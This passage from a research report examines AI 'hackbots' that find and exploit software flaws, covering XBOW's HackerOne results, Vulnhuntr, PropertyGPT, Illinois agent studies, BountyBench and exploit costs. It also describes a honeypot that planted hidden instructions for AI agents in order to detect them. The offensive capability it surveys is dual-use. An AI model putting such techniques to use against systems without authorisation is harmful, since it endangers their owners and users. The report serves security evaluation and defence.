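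XBOW says its system found the Scoold flaw "completely autonomously", and the published record of the run supports this for the attack itself. The one-line description called Scoold "Stack Overflow in a JAR", meaning a version of the well-known programmers' website in a single Java file. This led the system to look for a stack overflow, a way of crashing a program. It eventually caused one, but the crash did not help it read the hidden file. Along the way, it had found how to get past the login, and it used this to reach the file.

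In *LabsAI's EDDI project path traversal*, Jurado (2024) describes the system trying various complicated ideas on EDDI without success before going back to a basic one that worked. In April, the Illinois group's lone agent had rarely changed course like this.

XBOW's staff narrowed the search considerably before these runs started. They picked the software, set up a private copy and usually told the system what result to aim for. For 2FAuth, they named the two types of flaw to look for, according to Jurado's *Stored Cross-Site Scripting (XSS) in 2FAuth* (2024). They also prepared the validators, which used a planted file for ZOO-Project and a browser for 2FAuth. After the runs, staff reported the flaws to the developers.

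Access to the code also helped. Waisman (2024) explains in *The Nightmare Before Christmas* that the system could skip the slow work of exploring ZOO-Project from the outside and concentrate on finding and exploiting bugs. These tests are therefore weaker evidence of how XBOW's system would have done against a company's private website. XBOW also wrote only about its successes, so the articles don't show how often the system attacked a program and found nothing.

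### Vulnhuntr and the claims to be first

Vulnhuntr, a free tool that the security company Protect AI released in 2024, reads the source code of Python programs rather than attacking them. It uses a language model, such as Anthropic's Claude 3.5, to look for seven types of serious flaw.

A web application often receives a user's input in one file and does something dangerous with it in another, and in 2024 a model could not take in a whole large project at once. Vulnhuntr therefore starts with a file that handles input and prompts the model for possible flaws. The model then requests further pieces of code until it has followed the input all the way through the program. Finally, the model writes an explanation, a suggested exploit and a confidence score from 1 to 10.

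Protect AI first trained models specifically on examples of vulnerable code, but they raised many false alarms and missed flaws that spanned several files. With the step-by-step method, the company reported that its tool found more than a dozen previously unknown, remotely exploitable flaws in a few hours. All were in popular open-source AI projects, and some would have let an attacker run code on the server.

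There is less evidence for these flaws than for XBOW's. Some developers had not yet released a fix when Protect AI made its announcement, so the company withheld details. It also did not say how many of the tool's reports were wrong. The tool can give different answers on different runs, and it is less accurate on projects that mix Python with other languages.

Vulnhuntr left people much more to do than XBOW's tests did. Protect AI recommends that users choose the files for the tool to examine, and on huntr, its platform for reporting flaws, it tells them in capital letters that they must confirm each finding themselves before reporting it. The tool suggests an exploit but leaves people to try it. Vulnhuntr is therefore better described as an AI code reviewer than as a hackbot, at least if a hackbot has to exploit what it finds.

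Its makers claim the "World's first autonomous AI-discovered 0day vulnerabilities", according to a copy of the project's description on Ecosyste.ms. But Atlantis had found its SQLite bug by early August, with less human help, and another security company, ZeroPath, dates its first discoveries to July. *Autonomous Discovery of Critical Zero-Days* (Karger, 2024) reports that ZeroPath's tool had found serious flaws in projects owned by Netflix, Salesforce and Hulu. Google's claim for Big Sleep is easier to defend because it covers only exploitable memory flaws in widely used software, which excludes both the web flaws and the Atlantis crash.

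By late 2026, AI systems were finding large numbers of unknown flaws in open-source software. Unit 42's *The Frontier AI Vulnerability Burst* describes one such system, built by the security company Palo Alto Networks, that finds, validates and reports them. Chin, Kim and colleagues also got Atlantis working outside the competition, where it found ten unknown bugs in eight projects. False positives are still a problem, and GitHub's *How to scan for vulnerabilities* lists them as a main challenge when models have more freedom to search.

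### Were attackers using hackbots?

Public evidence from 2024 suggests that attackers used language models mostly as assistants. In February, OpenAI and Microsoft reported closing the accounts of five hacking groups linked to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. The groups had used the models for research, translation and help with code, and one had asked about publicly known vulnerabilities. Neither company described an agent that found or exploited flaws by itself.

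*Hacking with AI*, published early in the year by DFRLab, a research lab at the US think tank the Atlantic Council, similarly found that language models did not appear to outperform existing tools at discovering vulnerabilities. It also found no evidence yet that they could carry out several phases of an attack without a person. The clearest benefit to attackers was in deceiving people, for example with convincing emails.

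DFRLab based these conclusions mostly on published work. Its own experiment, in June 2023, had only four participants, three of whom had never written code. They tried hacking exercises with either ChatGPT or a search engine. The chatbot helped them produce working commands faster, but they were poorly equipped to notice when it was wrong. The results are some evidence about beginners using a chatbot in 2023, but very little about agents. DFRLab's judgement on vulnerability discovery soon needed revising, because the first Illinois study appeared only in February 2024 and the discoveries of real flaws in SQLite came later that year.

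Neither of these sources could measure how many agents were attacking systems on the open internet. Researchers at Palisade Research, which studies risks from AI, tried to do so with honeypots, deliberately vulnerable servers set up to attract attackers. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024) describes honeypots at ten internet addresses in various countries. Some had names that made them look like government or defence systems.

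The servers contained hidden instructions for language models. An ordinary attack program would ignore these, but an agent might follow them and answer a simple question. A person could also answer, so the researchers timed the replies. Their own test agents typically replied within 1.7 seconds, faster than a person could read the text and type an answer.

In about three months ending in January 2025, the honeypot recorded 8,130,731 attempts and eight possible AI agents. The true number of agents may be lower, because Reworr and Volkov think one of the two attackers they describe in detail was probably a person who had followed the instructions. That attacker often took more than ten seconds between commands. The other had a median response time of 1.7 seconds and passed both tests.

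The count could also be too low, because an agent that ignored the hidden instructions would have looked like any other program. The servers offered only SSH, a service for logging in to a machine remotely, whereas most hackbots in 2024 attacked websites. A skilled group would have had little reason to use its best tools on an obviously weak server. The honeypot is good evidence that agents were rare among the automatic attacks that every public server receives, but it could easily have missed a few careful attackers with better targets.

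Attackers without a hackbot could also exploit the flaws that hackbots had found, once these were published, in systems that nobody had updated. The flaw that XBOW's system found in Scoold became public in October 2024. *Scoold* (2024), an entry in the security company CrowdSec's database of attacks, dates the first attempts to exploit it to July 2025 and lists 94 internet addresses that attempts have come from.

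## What did they achieve in bug bounties?

In most of XBOW's published 2024 tests on open-source software, its system attacked its own copy of the program, sometimes with access to the source code. A bug bounty is harder because the target is a live system that other hunters have already searched, and its code is usually hidden. According to XBOW, members of the security community asked how its system would do under these conditions, and the company turned to HackerOne to find out.

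One big advantage of a bounty record over a company's own tests is that somebody else judges the reports. The Star's *One of the best hackers in the US is an AI bot*, a reprint of a Bloomberg article, describes the process for XBOW. A person at XBOW checks the finding, and then the organisation that runs the software decides whether it is real. That organisation has little reason to accept a false report, because it has to fix any flaw it accepts and may have to pay a bounty for it.

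The record leaves out the sites that a system attacked without finding anything. It can also be unfair to the hunter. In an online discussion of XBOW's results, copied on frontpage, someone with almost eight years on HackerOne described waiting three years to be paid for a critical flaw. Outsiders can rarely inspect the flaws. Dolan-Gavitt of XBOW said in the same discussion that the company's write-ups were delayed because it was waiting for organisations to approve publication.

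### What the leaderboard measures

HackerOne ranks hunters by reputation points rather than by money. Under the current rules in HackerOne's *Reputation*, a new account starts with 100 points. A hunter gains 7 when an organisation accepts a report, loses 5 if the report is "not applicable" and loses 10 if it is spam. An informative report doesn't change the score. For a duplicate, a hunter can gain 2 points, gain nothing or lose 5, depending mainly on what happened to the original report and whether it was already public.

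A bounty adds between 10 and 50 points, depending on what the programme usually pays. Once a programme has paid ten bounties, a $200 bounty earns at least 25 points if the programme's average is $100, while a $2,000 bounty earns at most 15 if the average is $5,000. A hunter can therefore rank above someone who has made far more money.

Unpaid disclosure programmes also count towards the rankings, except for a category called Essential VDPs. According to HackerOne's *Leaderboards*, visitors can view the rankings for bounty programmes, disclosure programmes or both, over a chosen period. The country rankings include only people who have asked to appear in them.

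These rules reward volume. One accepted report with an exceptionally large bounty earns 57 points, while nine accepted reports with no bounty earn 63. This suits a system that can test thousands of websites at once.

### XBOW's first 65 reports

XBOW began using its system on HackerOne in earnest in the autumn of 2024. Prins quotes the company as saying it had "played around" with bug bounties while developing the product and ended up 11th in the United States. It had submitted 65 reports since September, 20 of them critical. The quotation covers about three months, so the ranking is from around December.

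This was a strong start for a company less than a year old. But XBOW did not say how many of the 65 reports the organisations had accepted, who had rated the 20 as critical, or which period the ranking covered. It also did not publish its 2024 earnings or the hours its staff had spent reviewing findings, so the 65 reports could have come from a very accurate system or from a less accurate one whose findings staff had carefully checked.

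In HackerOne's 2024 survey, 20 per cent of researchers considered AI essential. That figure measures people's reliance on AI, including chatbots and writing aids, rather than how many flaws hackbots found. It also excludes researchers who used AI, even daily, without considering it essential. In June 2025, Prins told Bloomberg that nearly all human hackers used AI to some extent.

### PropertyGPT

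Prins's other figures for 2024 came from PropertyGPT, a research system that looks for flaws in smart contracts. Smart contracts are blockchain programs that hold and move cryptocurrency, so a mistake in one can be very expensive.

In *PropertyGPT*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2024) set out to automate part of formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program obeys a stated rule, called a property. One property of a digital currency might be that all balances add up to the total supply. If the proof fails, the code may contain a flaw. Software can attempt the proof, but experts usually have to write the properties by hand for each contract.

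PropertyGPT uses GPT-4 to write these properties instead. Liu and colleagues collected 623 properties that people had written for 23 earlier projects. When the system receives new code, it searches this collection for similar code and gives the model the matching property. The model then writes a version for the new code. If the result does not compile, the system gives the model the error message and has it try again, up to nine times. The system ranks the properties that compile, and a separate program, the prover, checks the top-ranked ones against the contract.

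PropertyGPT detected nine of 13 flaws from the CVE catalogue and 17 of 24 past attacks. The best of the other tools tested on those 13 flaws detected five. Liu and colleagues then ran PropertyGPT on four projects that were offering bounties. It produced 22 findings, and the developers confirmed and fixed 12. The researchers received $8,256, or about $690 for each confirmed flaw.

These 12 were zero-days in the ordinary sense, unlike the flaws in the Illinois group's June study. One let an operator withdraw more than its share of the fees a contract had collected. As with the phone company's billing flaw, the program runs normally but allows something it shouldn't. PropertyGPT could look for such a flaw because its collection contained many examples of what ought to be true of a contract, whereas an agent attacking an unfamiliar website has to work out for itself what ought to be true of the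 site.

PropertyGPT counts as a hackbot under a broad definition because it is automated and AI does a meaningful part of the work. But it is far less autonomous than XBOW's system, because it follows the same steps in the same order every time and depends on source code and on rules that human experts wrote for other projects. It also audits code without attacking a running system, so it would not meet the stricter definition, which requires an exploit.

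### How many of XBOW's reports did organisations accept?

On 24 June 2025, XBOW announced that its system had reached first place on HackerOne's US leaderboard. This time it also gave the outcomes of the system's nearly 1,060 reports.

| Outcome by June 2025 | Reports | Share of decided reports |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | 130 | 15% |
| Triaged (accepted but not resolved) | 303 | 34% |
| Duplicate | 208 | 23% |
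| Informative | 209 | 24% |
| Not applicable | 36 | 4% |
| New | 33 | – |
| Pending review | 125 | – |

The outcomes add up to 1,044, which leaves about 16 reports unexplained. Of those 1,044, 886 had received a decision, and organisations had accepted 433 of the 886, or about 49 per cent.

XBOW's own figures contradict its statement in the same announcement that "every submission was confirmed by the program owners" as a real security issue. It is much easier to defend the weaker claim that most of the reports described real flaws. A duplicate usually describes a flaw that someone else had reported first, and adding the duplicates to the accepted reports gives 641 of 886, or 72 per cent. This may be slightly too high, since a report can also duplicate one that the organisation rejected.

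Some of the informative reports may also have been correct. According to XBOW, many of them went to programmes that excluded flaws in other companies' software or whole types of flaw. Dolan-Gavitt maintained in the discussion on frontpage that all the reported vulnerabilities were real and that each report came with a working demonstration. So 49 per cent probably underestimates how often XBOW was right, but it is a fair measure of how often the receiving organisation learned something new that it wanted to know.

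Acceptance rates also varied widely between programmes. One participant in the discussion looked at XBOW's public profile and counted 22 valid reports out of 24 closed at Walt Disney, but only three out of 43 at AT&T. Another pointed out that Disney paid no bounties while AT&T paid up to $5,000, and suggested that the market for flaws might be efficient, meaning that paid hunters may already have found the easy ones at AT&T. A third replied that Disney's programme covered many more systems and that AT&T's rules excluded more kinds of report. These explanations are all plausible, and two programmes are too few to choose between them.

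The June figures are only a rough guide to 2024, because XBOW had sent most of its reports in the previous 90 days. It gave severity ratings for 885 reports from that period, so it had submitted at most about 175 before then. In the autumn of 2024, it submitted 65 in roughly the same length of time. XBOW reached first place in June through a much larger effort in the spring of 2025, and the 49 per cent figure might have been different when it was sending fewer reports.

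Two of the gaps in the 2024 record remained unfilled. De Moor told CyberScoop that XBOW's system had earned less than it cost to run, but he did not say how much less (*Is XBOW’s success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?*). A participant in the online discussion asked how much of every morning XBOW's staff spent reviewing findings and what share of the findings were real, but nobody from the company answered.

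### The dispute over first place

Many security professionals thought that XBOW's rank exaggerated its ability, partly because so much of its work was for unpaid programmes. XBOW says that most of the 303 triaged reports went to unpaid disclosure programmes, so these programmes received at least 152 of the 433 accepted reports, and possibly well over half. People who hunt bugs for a living have little reason to search unpaid programmes, so a system working there has less competition and probably finds more easy flaws.

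Critics also thought the flaws were the easier kinds. Prins told CyberScoop that XBOW resembled hunters who make a living from many small findings, and that such tools did well on volume but not yet on "business impact". He put XBOW's score at around 17. The article calls this a reputation score, but it must be the separate impact score, which runs from 1 to 50, because even a new account has a reputation of 100.

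Amélie Koran, who has worked on security for Walmart and the US government, looked at XBOW's profile and saw mostly "surface material". Casey Ellis, the founder of the rival platform Bugcrowd, said the flaws varied widely in impact but were all fairly easy to test for and confirm automatically. This fits XBOW's design, because a validator needs a clear sign that an attack has succeeded.

However, a flaw that is easy to confirm can still be serious. HackerOne's *Hacking in the Age of AI* lists four types of flaw that hackbots were finding consistently. One of them, remote code execution, lets an attacker run programs on someone else's server. According to the same article, individual researchers still found most of the high-impact flaws worldwide.

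De Moor disagreed with the critics about complexity and promised to publish harder examples, but he also described a weakness to Bloomberg. On a medical website, somebody had to tell the system that prescriptions should be private. It did not infer that a pharmacist may see many patients' prescriptions but a patient may see only their own. The phone company's billing flaw would cause the same difficulty. But XBOW's system had found other users' prescriptions in a practice challenge the year before, so it could evidently exploit such a flaw in some circumstances.

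XBOW's best defence was the list of companies where it had found flaws. According to de Moor, it had reported flaws to more than a dozen well-known companies, including Amazon, Disney, PayPal and Sony. It also found a previously unknown flaw in GlobalProtect, a Palo Alto Networks product that employees use to connect to their company's network. The flaw affected more than 2,000 machines.

The severity ratings are also evidence of XBOW's ability, though weaker than they first appear. Programme owners rated 54 of the 885 recent reports critical, 242 high, 524 medium and 65 low, so 296 reports, a third of the total, were rated critical or high. But organisations had accepted only 433 reports altogether, so more than half of the rated reports were duplicates, rejected or still undecided. The number of serious flaws that XBOW was the first to report could therefore be far below 296.

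One participant in the discussion on frontpage argued that finding easy flaws was valuable in itself, because top researchers don't want to do this work, consulting firms can't cover everything, and the flaws stay open in the meantime. XBOW's rank is best read as evidence that it could find common flaws on live systems at a scale few people could match, not as proof that it was the best hacker in the United States. That ability is useful to both defenders and attackers.

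HackerOne soon changed the leaderboard to separate individuals from companies and other groups. Prins told CyberScoop that comparing XBOW with one person was misleading because XBOW had several people and venture funding behind it. HackerOne did not make the change just because XBOW used AI, since many individual hunters used it too.

Waisman (2025), in *XBOW on HackerOne*, announced on 18 August that XBOW had reached first place worldwide for the second quarter and that the company would stop trying to climb the rankings. It would concentrate on testing customers' software before release and use HackerOne mainly to try out experimental features. Waisman considered it proved that an AI could "perform at the highest level of security research", but reputation points are weak support for that claim. Because XBOW stopped competing, its later rankings are also poor evidence that human hunters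 had overtaken it.

Other scoring systems have since appeared. Microsoft (2026) announced that from July it would rank its most valuable researchers only by the bounties they had earned; it had previously used points as well. HackerOne's *Hacker Milestone Rewards Program*, which gives out software licences and merchandise, awards 3 points for a valid low-severity report and 15 for a medium-severity one. XBOW would probably have ranked lower on earnings than it did on reputation, because its reports included unpaid and medium-severity ones.

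### Human hunters in 2026

Human bounty hunting had not collapsed by 2026, though it might have if hackbots had been as good as the best people in 2025. Sprague (2026), in *AI Won't Make Bug Bounty Hunters Obsolete. It Makes Them Indispensable*, reports that researchers earned more than $47 million through HackerOne's bounty platform in the first half of 2026, over 25 per cent more than a year earlier. Kara Sprague is HackerOne's chief executive and has an obvious interest in the business surviving, but her figure is specific.

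Much of that money went to people who used AI, and the total does not separate their work from the AI's. Sprague also told Zorz (2026), in *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO*, that the number of programmes that included AI products had doubled in two years. These new targets could have increased payouts even if hackbots had taken over much of the older work.

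The kind of work did change. In HackerOne's 2026 survey, 68 per cent of researchers said that AI had pushed them towards more complex flaws with higher bounties. For 72 per cent, the fastest-growing category was flaws in business logic, such as a refund process that someone can abuse. Sprague expects routine findings to pay less. The Next Web's *AI is flooding bug bounties* reports that Google already pays less for routine flaws in Android and Chrome that AI can find, and more for difficult new exploits.

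The hunter Luke Stephens is more pessimistic about pay. In a summary by tl;dr sec, he says that anyone with a subscription to a leading model can now find critical flaws that once took years of experience to spot, so there are more reports and payouts are down. This is compatible with Sprague's total if more people are sharing the money or if each finding earns less. Both accounts suggest that the sceptics of 2025 were right that people would stay in the business, but less right about how long hunters could rely on the easier flaws for a living.

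### Thacker's hackbot

Joseph Thacker, who defined the word "hackbot" in February 2024, built a much more capable one in 2026 with a friend known as JD, a full-time cardiologist. In *we built a hackbot*, Thacker and JD (2026) report 126 findings from the first half of the year, which they sent to programmes on HackerOne, to Google's own bounty programme and directly to other organisations. Their list rates 49 findings critical and 39 high, which puts 70 per cent in the top two categories, compared with 33 per cent in XBOW's 90-day figures.

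Thacker and JD count 77 findings as accepted, 35 as duplicates and 14 as informative or not applicable. The 77 include reports that were still in review, so the accepted share of 61 per cent could fall. They prefer to add the duplicates, which makes 89 per cent "confirmed real". With duplicates included, XBOW's rate in 2025 was 72 per cent, but that figure leaves out undecided reports, while Thacker and JD's includes them.

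The 89 per cent figure covers only the findings on their final list. At first, about 80 per cent of the hackbot's raw findings were false positives. Thacker and JD added a second agent whose only job was to disprove the first one's claims, which reduced the rate to about 60 per cent.

The hackbot improved most once it could stay logged in to the sites it was testing. Before that, it had mostly produced duplicates and reports of little importance. Afterwards it found many critical flaws, including ones that let one user read or change another's data. These closely resemble the phone company's billing flaw and belong to a class that had been difficult for hackbots in 2025. PentesterLab also highlighted this change, and concluded that most of the work of turning a model into a useful researcher went into the system around it.

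Thacker and JD also give the model a lot of credit. Their agents began to find flaws independently with Claude 4.6, whereas earlier models had only sped up the pair's own work. The largest single bounty was $15,000, for a flaw that let an attacker take over an account with one click. Many of the serious findings were still awaiting payment in July 2026.

The post suggests that something like the "free-money machine" of Thacker's 2024 essay arrived in December 2025, when it became feasible for any skilled hacker to run an agent at scale and make a profit.

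## What did a run cost?

A hackbot makes a profit only if it earns more from flaws than it spends finding them. The most detailed public spending figures for 2024 come from the Illinois group's three studies, which counted only the fees for using the model. These fees depend on how many tokens the model reads and writes. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one.

People often confuse three costs. The cost per run is the cost of one attempt, whether or not it succeeds. The cost per successful exploit also includes the failed attempts. If an attempt costs $4 and half of all attempts succeed, each success costs $8 on average. The cost per new flaw is the total cost of a search divided by the number of flaws found, when nobody knew beforehand whether there were any. It includes the money spent on targets with nothing to find, so it can be many times higher than the cost per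 exploit.

### The three Illinois studies

For the February study of practice websites, Fang and colleagues measured fees averaging $4.19 per run over five runs. The agent succeeded on 42.7 per cent of its attempts, so the average cost of a success was $9.81 ($4.19 divided by 0.427). They mistakenly describe this figure as the cost of attempting to hack a website.

Five runs are a small sample for estimating cost, because some attacks took far longer than others. Successful ones averaged from 5 to 48 tool calls, depending on the flaw. The average cost also hides large differences in success rate. At $4.19 a run, each successful exploit cost $4.19 for a flaw that the agent exploited every time, and about $21 for one that it exploited once in five tries. The agent never exploited four of the 15 flaws, so they have no cost per success.

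The $9.81 per success also includes repeated successes against the same flaw. Five tries at each of 15 flaws makes 75 runs, which would cost about $314. The agent succeeded in 32 of them but exploited only 11 different flaws, so the cost was about $29 per flaw exploited. An attacker would normally stop after the first success, which would lower that to roughly $15.

In Fang and colleagues' April study of one-day flaws, an average run cost $3.52. It used 347,000 input tokens, which cost $3.47 at $10 per million, and 1,700 output tokens, which cost 5 cents at $30 per million. With the catalogue description, the agent succeeded 40 per cent of the time, so a successful exploit cost $8.80 on average.

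Almost all of the money was spent on the text the agent read. Its tools returned whole web pages and long terminal logs, and the agent read an average of about 14,000 tokens per action.

The June team of agents cost more per run. Zhu and colleagues report an average of $4.39 and a success rate of 18 per cent, which works out at $24.40 per successful exploit. Each success probably still cost less than a lone agent's would have, because the lone agent's success rate without descriptions of the vulnerabilities was 4.3 times lower. If the lone agent cost $3.52 a run, as it had in April, each of its successes would have cost about $84.

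Zhu and colleagues also tried cheaper models in the same team. A run cost $0.30 with Llama 3.1 and $1.41 with Qwen 2.5, but neither model exploited any vulnerabilities. Qwen's price per token was less than a third of Llama's, yet its runs cost almost five times as much. Judging by the prices, Qwen used about 1.6 million tokens a run, while Llama, which often refused the work, used about 100,000.

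### Paying to search

Fang and colleagues did not publish a separate cost for running the April agent without descriptions of the flaws. In that test, it exploited one of 15 flaws, with five tries at each. If each of the 75 runs cost $3.52, exploiting that one flaw cost $264. With descriptions, the agent exploited 13 flaws for the same $264, or about $20 each.

This illustrative figure assumes that runs cost the same with and without descriptions. The difference is probably small, since the agent took only about an eighth fewer actions without a description. If the fees fell in proportion, the total would be about $231. A larger uncertainty is that the figure depends on a single success. When the group tried the lone agent on the June flaws, again without descriptions, it exploited about three out of 14, which would be roughly $82 per exploited flaw.

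| Test | Cost per run | Cost per successful exploit | Cost per different flaw, with five tries at each |
|---|---|---|---|
| February, practice websites | $4.19 | $9.81 | $29 |
| April, with descriptions | $3.52 | $8.80 | $20 |
| April, without descriptions | $3.52 (assumed) | – | $264 |
| June, team without descriptions | $4.39 | $24.40 | $51 |

The last column is a calculation from the published success rates and costs per run, not a figure from the studies.

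Every target in the table had a flaw, so of the group's tests, only the February trial on about 50 real websites can be used to estimate the cost of finding a new one. The trial found one minor flaw and would have cost about $210, assuming one run per site and $4.19 a run. Both assumptions could be wrong. Fang and colleagues do not state how many runs they made on each site, and five per site would have cost about $1,050.

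One success in 50 is compatible with a true success rate between about 0.05 and 11 per cent. At $4.19 a run, the average cost of finding a flaw on such sites could therefore be as low as $40 or higher than $8,000. Neither figure includes the researchers' time. They had picked old sites that seemed neglected, so flaws on randomly chosen sites would probably cost more to find.

The cost of finding a new flaw depends on how common flaws are. Suppose the June team kept its 18 per cent success rate on sites that had a suitable flaw. If one site in ten had one, the cost per flaw would rise from $24.40 to $244, and if one in a hundred did, it would be $2,440. The cost is likely to be nearer the higher figure for a well-guarded bounty programme, because other hunters have already removed many of the flaws. A bounty hunter also needs to be the first to report a flaw. In XBOW's figures from June 2025,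 organisations had accepted only about half of the reports they had judged, which would roughly double the cost of each accepted one.

### Were the agents cheaper than people?

The group compared each of its costs with an estimate of what a human expert would cost. All three estimates are based on a rate of $50 an hour, or roughly $100,000 a year.

For their February paper, Fang and colleagues carried out several of the attacks themselves and estimated that a person would need about 20 minutes to check a website for one vulnerability. Five attempts would take 100 minutes and cost about $80, about eight times as much as the agent. In their April paper, they allowed a person 30 minutes per flaw, which would cost $25, or 2.8 times as much as the agent. In the June paper, Zhu and colleagues allowed a person an hour and a half to explore a website, which would cost $75, about three times as much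 as the agents.

The group guessed these figures without timing any professionals, and says they are rough. They are also inconsistent, since only the February estimate multiplies the human's time by five attempts. Without that, it would be about $17, less than twice the agent's cost. The 30 minutes for April may be too long for some flaws, since an expert could presumably have used the short public exploits that Rohlf found.

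More seriously, the comparison leaves out the human work that the agent required. Somebody had to write the harness, choose the reading material, set up the targets and read the logs to see which runs had succeeded. In April, the agent cost $16.20 less per exploit than the human expert, which is the price of about 19 minutes of the expert's time. Each success took an average of two and a half runs, so if someone spent more than eight minutes checking each run, the agent would have cost more than the expert.

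The other two studies fare better under the same calculation. In the June study, the difference of about $50 would pay for an hour of checking per exploit, or 11 minutes per run. An automatic validator would reduce this work, though it would cost something to build. Reporting the flaw affects the comparison less, because a human tester has to do that too.

Whether the harness is worth building depends on how often its owner uses it. The April agent was a short program, but suppose one person took a week to design and test it. At $50 an hour, that week would cost $2,000. If the agent saved $16.20 per exploit, it would need to exploit about 123 flaws to recover that cost. The harness would be a poor investment for a single penetration test but a very good one for a company that scans thousands of systems.

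The cost comparisons also omit factors that favour the agent. Employing a specialist costs more than the salary, and hiring a consultant usually costs more still. An agent can also work on hundreds of sites at the same time, whereas hiring hundreds of experts for an afternoon is hardly possible. The studies are good evidence that model fees were already low enough in 2024 to make automated attacks on known flaws affordable, but much weaker evidence that a hackbot was cheaper than a professional for the whole job.

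### BountyBench

In May 2025, *BountyBench*, by Zhang, Ji and colleagues, collected 40 flaws from 25 open-source systems. Bounty programmes had already paid between $10 and $30,485 for each flaw. One closely resembles the phone company's billing flaw. On Lunary, a platform for AI developers, a user could delete another user's project because the software did not check whose project it was.

The researchers gave five agents three types of task: finding and demonstrating a flaw without a description, exploiting a flaw from a description, and repairing a flaw. The agents had the source code and a running copy of the software. The costs per success below are each agent's total fees divided by its number of successes, assuming that the fees cover all its attempts at the 40 tasks.

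| Agent | Undescribed flaws found | Cost per flaw found | Described flaws exploited | Cost per exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2 | $93 | 23 | $1.73 |
| OpenAI Codex CLI | 2 | $35 | 13 | $1.17 |
| Custom agent, GPT-4.1 | 0 | – | 22 | $0.25 |
| Custom agent, Gemini 2.5 | 1 | $66 | 16 | $0.65 |
| Custom agent, Claude 3.7 | 2 | $101 | 27 | $2.34 |

Across all five agents in BountyBench, a successful find cost about $81 and a successful exploit about $1.33, roughly a 60-fold difference. The Illinois results of April 2024 also suggested that finding a vulnerability costs more than exploiting a known one, but they relied on a single success in which the agent had no description of the vulnerability. BountyBench has seven successful finds, which is still a small sample.

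Zhang and colleagues report that the agents completed finding tasks worth $5,855 in bounties, about ten times the $568 in fees for those tasks. Nobody could have collected the bounties, because the programmes had already paid other people for these flaws. The total also combines the results of five separate agents, so if two of them found the same flaw, its bounty counts twice. Bounties vary so much that one lucky find can greatly change the total. Codex's finds were worth almost twice as much as Claude Code's, although both agents found the same number of flaws.

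When the researchers told the agents what type of weakness to look for, the value of the finding tasks they completed rose to $10,275. Repairs were worth far more, at $47,821 in total. Codex repaired 36 of the 40 flaws for $21 in fees, or about 58 cents each.

### Harder exploits and larger bills

By January 2026 a single run could cost ten times as much as in the Illinois studies, because the tasks were much harder. In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, Heelan had agents built on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 write exploits for a previously unknown flaw in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript. The agents produced more than 40 different exploits across six scenarios with different goals and protections. GPT-5.2 succeeded in every scenario, and Opus 4.5 in all but two.

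Each run had a limit of 30 million tokens, which cost about $30 with Opus 4.5. That is about $1 per million, a tenth of GPT-4's input price in 2024, but the limit is 86 times the average run's usage in the April study. Most scenarios took less than an hour. The hardest took GPT-5.2 just over three hours and 50 million tokens. The successful run cost about $50, but Heelan had several agents working at once and puts the true cost closer to $150.

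These are costs per exploit, and the agents knew which flaw to attack. Heelan had found the flaw with an earlier agent, and the $150 does not include the cost of that search. Heelan also warns that QuickJS is at least ten times simpler than the equivalent parts of Chrome and Firefox.

Hacktron, a company that sells AI security testing, has published costs for more complicated targets. According to Security Affairs' *AI Model Claude Opus turns bugs into exploits for just $2,283*, its chief technology officer, Mohan Pedhapati, used Claude Opus 4.6 in April 2026 to build a working attack on the outdated copy of Chrome inside the chat program Discord. The project took a week and 2.3 billion tokens, again at about $1 per million. VPN Central's *Researcher says Claude Opus helped build a working Chrome exploit chain* says Pedhapati spent about 20 hours guiding the model. At the Illinois group's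 rate of $50 an hour, his time would add $1,000, and an expert in browser attacks would normally charge much more than that rate.

Hacktron's best-known result came in July 2026. In *Hacking OpenAI*, rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob (2026) describe combining a flaw in an image-processing library with a weakness in OpenAI's sign-in system to gain access to employees' accounts. OpenAI paid them $6,500, which it said was for the sign-in weakness alone, since its bounty programme excluded the forum where the attack began.

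The team then looked for the same kind of image flaw at Slack, Meta and elsewhere. *Claude Didn’t Hack OpenAI. OpenAI’s OpSec Did* (Trent, 2026) puts the token bill for this wider campaign at under $3,000. One bounty would have more than covered the model fees, but probably not the labour. The first attack took three researchers just under 72 hours. If each worked three eight-hour days, their time would come to $3,600 at $50 an hour, more than the fees for the entire campaign, which lasted months. Some attacks succeeded only after thousands of image uploads, according to Hacktron's *HEIF Heist*.

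Both figures come from Hacktron, a vendor describing its own successes. They are believable as token costs, partly because the price per token matches Heelan's, but they exclude whatever the company spent on failed projects.

### Which way have costs moved?

The cost of finding or exploiting a given flaw has fallen steeply. Zhu and colleagues noted that the price of GPT-4o had halved in six months, and predicted that falling prices alone would make an agent of the same ability three to six times cheaper within one to two years.

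Better models have probably made more difference than lower prices, because cheap tokens don't help if the model never produces a working exploit. During the OpenAI work, Claude Opus 4.8 spent several sessions without producing an exploit that worked reliably under the forum software's normal protections. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Von der Backport-Lücke zum OpenAI-Konto*, its successor, Opus 5, had one working on a local Mac within three hours of receiving the same task, and then adapted it to the forum's software.

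The clearest price comparison comes from another vendor, Xint. Its *The falling cost of a hack* describes testing whether several models could find the same critical flaw in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The flaw was not in their training data. The best model available eight months earlier spent 25 hours and $350 without finding it. One model found it in July 2026 for $43, and another found it in September for $4.24, in 13 minutes.

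A tenfold fall in cost over two months is remarkable, but it concerns a single flaw that Xint chose and already knew was there. Xint also has a commercial interest in arguing that ordinary attackers can now afford to find flaws, because it sells software that finds them. The cost per finding is close to the $4.24 cost of a run only if the model succeeds almost every time.

A cheaper model is sometimes the better buy. Hacktron's *why mythos doesnt matter for us* reports how often eight models found two known flaws inside the company's own system. Gemini 3.1 Flash found one flaw in nine of ten runs and the other in all ten, at an average of about $3.70 a run. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost about $122 a run and found both flaws less often. But Flash also produced about 264 findings a run, which must be sorted into real and false. A person spending five minutes on each would take 22 hours and cost $1,100,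 about 300 times the model fees.

Total spending may not have fallen, because people have used cheaper tokens to attempt harder targets. There is still very little public evidence on what it costs to find a new flaw in software that may not have one. Heelan has asked AI companies to publish how many tokens they used attacking difficult software such as Firefox or the Linux kernel, and how many exploits they got, even if they got none.

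## How much human work did they still need?

Token costs don't include human labour, and even systems that their makers called fully autonomous needed some. The most detailed public account of this labour is XBOW's June 2025 article on how it reached first place on HackerOne's US leaderboard. XBOW wrote there that its system "requires no human input", but also described staff working on the choice of targets, the programmes' rules and the final reports.

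### What XBOW's staff did

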